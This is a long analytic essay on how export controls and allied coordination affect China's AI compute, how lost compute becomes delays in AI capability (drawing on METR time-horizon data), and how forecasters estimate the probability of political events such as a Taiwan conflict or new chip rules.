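The historian Chris Miller said in a talk reported by Carnegie Mellon University that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip on its own. American export controls on chipmaking tools therefore work only if the other countries that make such tools join them. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China many competing machines. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government had already blocked exports of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced immersion machines, which use an older technology.

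Chinese factories used the interval to buy machines, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. A forecaster who assumed in October 2022 that all three countries were restricting sales would have been nine to eleven months early, and would not have counted the machines China bought in the meantime.

Each ally has a reason not to match American restrictions on chip sales to China, because its own companies can take the sales that American companies give up. Long (2025) estimates in *Decoupling Risks* that if American chip companies stopped all sales to China, companies in four allied economies would together gain about $62 billion in sales, four-fifths of what the American companies would lose.

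| Ally | Gain in sales | What it contributes to controls | What the US can withhold or offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $21 billion | Memory | Military protection; licences for Korean factories in China |
| European Union | $15 billion | Lithography machines | American-made parts for ASML's machines |
| Taiwan | $14 billion | Chip manufacturing | Arms sales; American customers |
| Japan | $12 billion | Tools and materials | Military protection; American customers |

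The estimate covers all kinds of chips, so it overstates the temptation to sell advanced AI chips alone. A European Commission study, summarised in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026), found that American chip exports to China had fallen by 22 to 36% and that suppliers in other countries had stepped in to fill the gap.

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modelled this kind of bargaining. In their work a dominant country can demand a costly action from another only up to the point where refusing becomes the cheaper choice. With one term added for the ally's own security interests, the condition is

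profit the ally gives up ≤ loss if the dominant country cuts it off + value the ally itself puts on holding China back

The United States can therefore bring in a reluctant ally by making stronger threats, compensating it for lost sales, or persuading it that China is a danger. Threats have a long-term drawback, however. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) shows that countries at risk of being pressured reduce their dependence in advance, even when that makes trade less efficient for everyone.

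They also find that power rises disproportionately as a country or coalition nears control of the entire supply of an input. In a standard trade economics formula, if buyers can substitute moderately well between suppliers (an elasticity of substitution of 2), losing suppliers with a market share s multiplies the input's effective price by 1 ÷ (1 − s). A coalition with 99% of supply can therefore raise the price its target faces 100-fold. If a member with a 10% share leaves, the coalition controls 89% and the increase is about 9-fold. A small supplier that defects can thus remove most of the penalty, provided it can expand production enough to serve the target.

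The formula also applies to China's hold on rare earths. If the United States could get 20% of its supply elsewhere, a ban would increase its cost fivefold, compared with tenfold if it could get only 10%. This supports the conclusion of the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) that the United States can't become self-sufficient in chips but could use second suppliers and mineral reserves to greatly reduce China's leverage.

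In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Britain and others. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, were not among the first signatories, and the declaration doesn't oblige its members to adopt export controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone and that Western countries need to combine their markets so that their firms have enough customers to expand. A combined market would give allies more to lose by leaving than a declaration alone does.

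American policy also affects whether allies keep their export controls. An ally has little reason to give up sales to China while Washington licenses Nvidia to sell there, as it did with the H200 in January 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between striking deals with China and enforcing controls strictly, and forecasts a policy somewhere in between. A forecaster could make allied controls depend on American ones, with allies following nine to eleven months after Washington tightens its controls and becoming more likely to defect after it loosens them.

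## From lost compute to delayed capabilities

A forecaster who knows how many chips a policy removes still has to work out how much later AI systems will reach a given level of skill. Suppose compute grows by a factor of g each year and a shock divides it by k. Compute falls back to an earlier level, and regaining the lost ground takes

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If compute grows 4-fold a year, halving it sets it back half a year, because 4^0.5 = 2. At that rate, the 31-fold American compute advantage in the Institute for Progress's ban scenario would amount to a lead of about 2.5 years.

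The result depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster uses.

| Compute falls to | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 4× a year, plus free use of algorithms that improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1/7 | 25 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| 1/31 | 45 months | 30 months | 17 months |

Epoch AI's figure for growth in the world's new chip capacity is 2.5 times a year, and growth at a leading company is closer to 4 times a year. The last column describes a country that loses chips but can still copy others' algorithms. Its effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so the same shortfall delays it less. The middle row is roughly China's position in Epoch AI's customs data.

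### When compute grows more slowly

A one-off loss of compute delays every later milestone by the same amount, while slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the yearly growth factor drops from 4 to 2, every wait doubles, because compute now needs two years to grow as much as it did in one. A system that was one year away arrives a year late, and one that was four years away arrives four years late. If the government lifts the policy after three years and growth returns to its earlier rate, compute stays 8-fold below its original path and later milestones arrive a year and a half late.

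Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, extended this reasoning from compute to skill, which they measured by time horizon using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and runs each AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time the humans took. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

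The derivation has four steps. All of them use logarithmic growth rates, so a fall from 4-fold to 2-fold growth a year counts as halving.

1. The horizon Y depends on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A the quality of algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better. With E for experimental compute, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
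3. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
4. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, C and E grow together, and growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Because the horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, the researchers concluded that γ was constant. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. With those values, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months when compute grows 4-fold a year, close to what METR had measured.

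The model also splits the delay from a one-off loss of compute into two parts. About half comes from training the next AI model on fewer chips. The other half builds up over the following months because running fewer experiments slows algorithmic progress. A company that loses half its compute, when that compute normally grows 4-fold a year, falls about three months behind at first and six months behind later. If it can copy its rivals' algorithms, it has only the first delay, so the last column of the table shows three months.

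### How good the evidence is

Whitfill and his co-authors tested one prediction of the model. If algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales. They used two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

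The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so its biggest model had less data than it needed. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. Two families are still a small sample. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR normally does.

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. If the past trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown they forecast 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the milestone by seven years. The delay is longer because the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are always shorter than those it can complete half the time, so more of the progress to one-month tasks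 happens after compute growth has slowed.

The result depends on the assumptions. If extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scales, as the flattening may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. If the number of human researchers also drives algorithmic progress, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The second step of the derivation makes a bigger assumption, that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Adding human researchers to the derivation doesn't remove the problem, because their number doesn't grow as AI improves. Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration begins.

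### METR's measurements in 2026

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is 10-fold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the old trend. At this pace, models would reach one-month tasks (about 170 working hours) around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than under the trend in the Whitfill paper and six years earlier than in its slowdown case.

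A slowdown that starts in 2028 can't delay a milestone that arrives in 2027. Faster progress therefore reduces the effect of slow-acting policies on near-term milestones, much as it does for bans on chipmaking tools.

At the new pace, horizon also no longer grows in proportion to compute. With the fitted multiplier of 0.89, compute would have to grow more than 13-fold a year to produce that pace. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic's compute grows about 6-fold a year, if its compute spending grows 4-fold and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much performance, so something besides compute has sped up.

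One possible cause of the acceleration is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could scale it up quickly while it was still a small part of their compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took a sizeable share of spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes successful attempts easy to reward. Progress may have sped up less in skills that are harder to check.

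The other candidate is AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. Its central result, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI automation, but outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

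Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out what such a speed-up requires in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, doubling the pace of progress without faster compute growth requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If experiments and research labour matter equally for algorithms, labour must rise 9-fold. Because new ideas get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate for today is a 10-fold boost to labour. Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold.

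These results contradict the assumption that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of that view, although a bottleneck could still appear later.

AI systems that do research could make the delays from lost compute shorter or longer. If they design better experiments and waste fewer of them, a company short of chips can keep improving its algorithms, and the Whitfill delay estimates would be too long. But these AI researchers also need chips, so a company that loses half its chips must run fewer of them, fewer experiments or both, and the slower progress leaves it with weaker AI researchers the following year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the evidence most likely to show which effect is larger.

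Time horizon estimates have also become less precise. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks are longer, but METR mostly estimated how long people would need to complete them.

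Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons 2.3-fold in either direction, which equals about four months of progress at the current pace.

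Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a deeper problem for the Whitfill model. He found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are 10-fold increases. If so, γ varies with task length, and a slope fitted to small models may be wrong for tasks that take weeks.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with those measured from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast date for AI doing a month of real work should therefore be later than the benchmark date, and a delay in one date doesn't directly imply an equal delay in the other.

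### The measured lag between American and Chinese models

China offers a test of the delay formula, because researchers have measured both its compute and its models' capabilities. Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results for particular skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, 8 of which are private, so developers can't see the questions.

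| What the test covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The average lag of four months equaled 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A single release can move such figures by months. On the index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek's V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on record. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and the smallest gap in the 17-benchmark comparison dates from that month.

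The formula predicts a much longer lag of 17 months for China, given a 7-fold compute gap and compute growing 4-fold a year. By the same formula, a three-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only 1.4-fold, and a lag of six and a half months to 2.1-fold. The lag on private benchmarks is closest to the roughly nine months predicted for a country that copies algorithms freely. The match may be a coincidence, because the benchmarks and the customs data may not cover the same months.

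The open-weight lag may overstate China's lag, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. But American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the two countries' best models is probably wider than the gap between their public ones.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

The best-supported explanation is that a single training run uses only a small share of a country's chips. A frontier run took about 2.5% of the world's chips in 2025, so China, which had a tenth of them, could have done one with a quarter of its chips. Even DeepSeek, with barely 1% of the world's compute, could in principle have matched such a run by using all its chips for two and a half times as long. This slack may not last. If the largest run's share of the world's chips doubled each year, it would reach 10% in 2027, about China's entire share.

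Chinese companies also seem to spend less of their compute on experiments. In Denain and Wu's estimates, the final run's share of research compute was more than twice as large at MiniMax as at OpenAI. A company that had a seventh of OpenAI's research compute and divided it as MiniMax did would have a final run about a third the size of OpenAI's. If it copied algorithms freely, it would be about five months behind by the formula, which is within the range of most of the measurements. This rests on MiniMax alone, since Z.ai's share was much closer to OpenAI's.

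A follower can skip experiments only if methods spread, and there is good evidence that they do. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year.

The stability of the lag supports the same conclusion. It was about three months in October 2025, four in the first months of 2026 and three again in December, although the December figure uses a different index. METR estimates that over the same period Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. If Chinese companies had kept to the old speed, a four-month lag would have grown to ten months within a year. They must have sped up nearly as much, unless most of Anthropic's gain is in unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone.

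Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could explain part of this speed. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is less useful for passing the leader than for following it, because the stronger model has to exist first. A forecast in which China overtakes the United States therefore has to include some other source of progress.

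Rough estimates exist for rented chips. If they add 60% to China's compute, as King's calculation allows, and the forecaster subtracts them from the American total, the 7-fold gap shrinks to about 4-fold. For a country that copies algorithms freely, the predicted lag falls from nine months to seven. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reverse some of that reduction. If Chinese companies lost every rented chip and found no replacement, the formula implies a lag two to three months longer, though only after models trained under the new rule come out. Smuggled chips also narrow the gap, but nobody knows exactly how much.

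Finally, benchmarks may miss the advantages of scale. The wider gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the followers' capabilities, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that closed companies could gain an advantage by using feedback from their many users to improve their models through reinforcement learning. The stable lag gives this prediction little support so far.

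The effect of lost compute on how much AI a country can use is more certain. A benchmark tests one copy of a model, but a country's output from AI depends on how many copies it can run. With a seventh of the compute, China can run about a seventh as many copies of an equally demanding model, even if its best model is only three months behind. As AI systems take over more research, running fewer copies could also lengthen the lag. The number of AI researchers a country can run would then partly determine who builds the next model, and copying the leader's published methods would make up for less of the missing compute.

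## Estimating the probability of political events

The delays in the previous section all start from a shock that has already happened. To combine several possible shocks, a forecaster also needs the probability of each. Political-risk analysts, who advise investors, insurers and governments, have several methods for this, some of which do not produce a probability.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Use in a compute forecast |
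|---|---|---|---|
| News index | Newspaper articles | Monthly level of tension | Growth in investment |
| Country-risk rating | Analysts' scores, bond prices | A score or a borrowing premium | Cost of building in a country |
| Base rate | Past events | Probability per year | Wars, rule changes |
| Forecasting tournament | Many people's judgements | Probability by a date | Specific decisions |
| Prediction market | Bets | A price close to a probability | Events in the next few months |
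| Bargaining model | Positions and influence of those involved | Likely content of a policy | Size of an export quota |

### News indices and country ratings

The best-known news index comes from two economists at the US Federal Reserve. In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) calculate the share of articles in ten newspapers each month that discuss wars, terrorism, military build-ups and similar dangers. They scale the index so that its long-run average is 100. If 3% of articles match on average and 6% match this month, the index is 200. It starts in 1985, and a version based on three newspapers goes back to 1900. They chose the search words partly by listing the most common words and word pairs in two books on geopolitics (*Online Appendix*, 2021).

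The index jumps where a historian would expect, for example at the Cuban Missile Crisis and after the attacks of September 2001. High values also tend to come before falls in investment, employment and stock prices, and investment falls more in exposed industries. In their 2019 draft, the two economists attributed the harm mostly to the threat of bad events, but in the revised paper they concluded that both threats and actual events do damage. A forecaster who relied on the draft might have expected AI investment to recover once a war had begun.

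A compute model could use the index to adjust the growth of spending, but the adjustment would probably be small. If a jump in the index cut spending on AI chips by 2%, the loss would equal about eight days of growth in new chip capacity. The index also can't give the probability of any particular event, and neither can the World Economic Forum's survey of perceived risks. Geoeconomic confrontation ranked first in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), but the ranking doesn't show whether its probability is 5% or 50%.

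Country-risk ratings have a similar problem. The International Country Risk Guide, which the PRS Group sells to companies, scores political stability out of 100 points across 12 components. External conflict counts for at most 12 points, the same as government stability. A well-governed country that faces a serious threat of invasion, such as Taiwan, can therefore score higher than a badly governed one that faces no threat.

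Bond markets give a probability of government default. If insuring a government's debt costs 1% of the debt's value a year, and investors expect to recover 40% after a default, the implied chance of default is about 0.01 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7% a year. This is usually too high, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Geert Bekaert, Campbell Harvey and two other finance economists used ratings to isolate the part of government borrowing costs that comes from political risk. Where that part was one percentage point lower, inflows of foreign direct investment were about 12% higher. A forecaster could use such a figure to estimate investment in data centres in the Gulf, where lenders may now charge more.

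### Base rates and hazard rates

For a war, analysts usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. China has not invaded Taiwan in the 77 years since 1949. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to handle events that have never occurred, gives an annual probability of (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2), here 1 ÷ 79, or 1.3%. But for most of that time China lacked the ships and aircraft to try. Counting only the last ten years gives 1 ÷ 12, or 8.3%. The choice of period changes the estimate more than sixfold, and there is no statistical way to determine which period is right.

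Once a forecaster has chosen a yearly hazard rate h, the probability over n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

At 3% a year, that gives 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%, over three years and 14% over five.

The hazard rate can vary from year to year. In October 2026, American officials thought an invasion unlikely before 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*. They thought Beijing might become more inclined to use force after that if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing considers separatist, won a fourth straight term in Taiwan's 2028 election. A forecaster who agreed might use 1% for 2027 and 5% for each of the next two years, which gives 10.7% over three years. The total is close to the constant-hazard figure, but a forecast ending in 2027 would use 1% instead of 3%.

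### How long American chip rules stay the same

Rule changes are frequent enough for a better estimate. The twelve changes to American chip controls came an average of 4.5 months apart. If changes arrive at random at that average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of no change in t months is e^(−t/4.5), which is less than two in a million for five years.

That figure is too low because the average rests on only eleven intervals. Allowing for this raises the chance to about 1 in 6,600. At the slower pace of the first 26 months, one change every 13 months, the chance of five years without a change is about 1%. All these figures also assume that rule changes keep occurring by the same process. If there were a 5% chance of a US–China deal that froze the rules for five years, that 5% would matter more than everything else in the calculation. Even so, a forecast that holds chip policy constant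 to 2031 assumes something that probably has less than a one in ten chance of happening.

If the average pace of changes and the past ratio of eight tightenings to four loosenings held for another five years, there would be about nine more tightenings and four or five more loosenings. The rules would have roughly a one in ten chance of ending up looser than they are now. This estimate wrongly treats every change as equally important, although the October 2022 rule mattered far more than some later ones.

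### Experts, crowds and AI forecasters

Human judgement can use information that a base rate ignores, but experts have a poor record of predicting politics. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Their predictions were barely more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue.

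Experts did better on some slow-moving questions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. If the pattern carries over, specialists may be worth consulting about China's chip industry but have less of an advantage on Taiwan. This fits a RAND comparison in which a structured expert workshop was slightly more accurate than a crowd about whether China could make advanced lithography machines, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026).

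Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting competition. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by training volunteers, averaging their answers and giving more weight to people with good records. The top 2%, whom the team called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. These results may not apply to a five-year compute forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* points out that IARPA favoured questions that were easy to write and score, at the expense of policy relevance.

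The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI systems now likely forecast about as well as the best people (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) is more useful for anyone building a model. It reports that on questions where ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, 442 entrants scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it. AI forecasters are therefore most useful for the many policy questions that no market covers.

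People and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, a forecast that proved wrong within months. Because governments react to what AI systems can do, people who underestimate AI progress will probably also underestimate how much regulation there will be.

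### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents suggests a probability of 3%. *Taiwan Invasion Market Holds Steady Following KMT Leader's China Visit* (Miller, 2026) reports that a contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of June traded at 3 cents in April 2026. The contract covered only 75 days, and the same probability in every 75-day period would amount to 14% a year.

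The price was probably too high, and nobody corrected it partly because the market was small. That day, traders bought contracts with a face value of about $130,000 for $3,900. A trader who had sold all of them would have put up $126,000 to earn at most $3,900, too little to interest most professionals.

Markets on military action can be very accurate just before the event. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a spike in bets on Polymarket, a large online market, an hour before the strikes on Iran began. Large bets there on unlikely military events have won 52% of the time, according to Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, which suggests that some bettors had inside information. An hour's warning is no help to someone planning a data centre. Insider trading could also harm the forecasts themselves, if officials who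 bet on a decision then have a reason to take it. Horvitz (2026) raises this wider worry in *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?*

### Bargaining models

Bargaining models estimate what a policy will contain, rather than whether something will happen, as crowds and markets do. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed the best-known bargaining model, which starts from each participant's preferred outcome, influence and level of concern. Its simplest form averages the preferred outcomes, weighting each by influence times concern.

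In this invented example, American officials decide how many AI chips China may buy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as many as it wants).

| Participant | Preferred outcome | Influence | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Nvidia | 90 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Security agencies | 10 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Congress | 10 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |

The weighted average is 42.5. If 100 stands for the 3.1 million B300-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's aggressive scenario, China gets 1.3 million. If the president's position moves to 20, the average falls to 33 and China gets 1.0 million.

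The CIA used Bueno de Mesquita's model in the 1980s, and one of the agency's analysts reported that about 90% of the model's forecasts were right. Most of those forecasts aren't public, so outsiders can't check the claim. Political scientists who tested rival models on European Union laws found that a simple weighted average did at least as well as far more complicated ones. But an average can't represent a veto, so the model above would have missed what happened to the H200, when Washington approved sales and Beijing kept most of the chips out.

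### Published probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public on AI and policy. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. If each deadline falls at the start of the year, the three expert medians imply a nearly constant hazard of 16 to 18% a year.

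Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models, though that distinction would probably matter little to a company that had suddenly lost its foreign customers.

For Taiwan, most published figures come from forecasting websites. On Metaculus, where users post probabilities and build up a scoring record, 886 forecasters have answered the user-written question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). RAND has its own crowd of forecasters, and its *Forecasted Questions* page lists a question about any invasion, blockade or attack. A market on Manifold, where users bet play money, covers an invasion before 2030. The last column converts each figure to a hazard rate.

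| Event | Source | Published probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2025 | 1% | 2% |
| Invasion by 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% | 3–5% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold, March 2026 | 33% | 10% |
| Invasion by 30 June 2026 | Market reported by Miller, April 2026 | 3% | 14% |
| Blockade before 2030 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
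| First restriction of an AI release by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 50% | 18% |

Estimates of the probability of an attack on Taiwan range from 2 to 14% a year, or 6 to 36% over three years. Different definitions can't explain this range, because RAND's question covers a blockade and any attack as well as an invasion, so its probability should be the highest of the four, yet it is the lowest. RAND's crowd gave a 1% chance over six months, while Metaculus's blockade figure implies about 6% for the same period. The crowds may disagree about what counts as a blockade, or RAND's forecasters may have expected the danger to come later. Commenters on the Manifold market cite another group of forecasters who put the chance of an invasion attempt by 2030 at 43%, with a range from 20 to 70%.

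Expert surveys are easy to misread because many report the share of experts who predict an event, rather than its probability. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed nearly 450 geopolitics experts in late 2025. According to Semafor, 70% predicted conflict over Taiwan within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier. That doesn't make the probability 70%, because if every expert had thought the chance was 55%, all of them might have predicted a conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake in *Introducing LEAP*, which at first presented predictions of how the panel would vote as probabilities of the outcomes. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

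Wording is a bigger problem for forecasts of chip rules. In November 2025, RAND's crowd began forecasting the question *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), which ran to the end of July 2026. Only measures that explicitly targeted the development of frontier AI and weren't limited to one country or entity counted. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales falls outside that definition, and the remote-access rule came after the deadline. A modeller who read a "no" as "no change in chip policy" would have been wrong. Written forecasts can be even vaguer. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), an analyst from the consultancy Eurasia Group judged the US–China truce "likely to deliver relative stability" for the rest of 2026. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55 to 80%, but it is unclear whether the November rule on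 remote access counts against "relative stability".

Forecasters have published few probabilities for a binding limit on training runs. Most of the 350 foreign-policy experts surveyed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* expected fragmented governance. They thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

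### Conditional questions

Forecasters can break such an event into parts with a question tree. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. Suppose that such an event would raise the chance of a binding limit by then to 20%, against 3% without one. The total is

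0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.03 ≈ 6%

The last two inputs are guesses, but the tree shows which one affects the total more. If the chance after an accident were 50%, the total would rise to about 10%.

*Future Indices*, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied a similar idea to US–China relations. It split broad scenarios into measurable quantities, such as military spending on AI research, and compared a crowd's forecasts with a projection of past data. Where the two differ, the crowd expects a break in the trend, which a compute forecaster needs to know about.

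Forecasts on conditional questions are hard to check. On Metaculus, four people estimated that the Taiwan Stock Index would end 2026 at 26,500 without an invasion and 16,600 with one, which is 37% lower. Metaculus then cancelled the invasion branch because the condition hadn't come true, so the forecasts in that branch can never be scored. AI forecasters don't yet solve this problem. According to Alexander, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

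A correct conditional forecast can still mislead about a policy's effect, because governments don't choose policies at random. Suppose that without a ban on chip sales, China's compute next year would be either 4 units or 2, with equal chances, and that a ban would cut either figure by a quarter. Washington is more worried in the 4-unit case, so it bans sales with 60% probability in that case and 20% in the other. China's compute then averages 2.63 units with a ban and 2.67 without one. A forecaster who compared these averages would conclude that bans do almost nothing, although each one removes 25% of China's compute.

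The remedy is to ask about the ban separately for each level of Chinese compute. Alexander notes that AI forecasters could do this for ten variables together, which would take about a thousand forecasts, more than any human panel could manage. Nobody has yet shown how well this method works. The institute is testing it on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

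### Rare events, secrecy and single leaders

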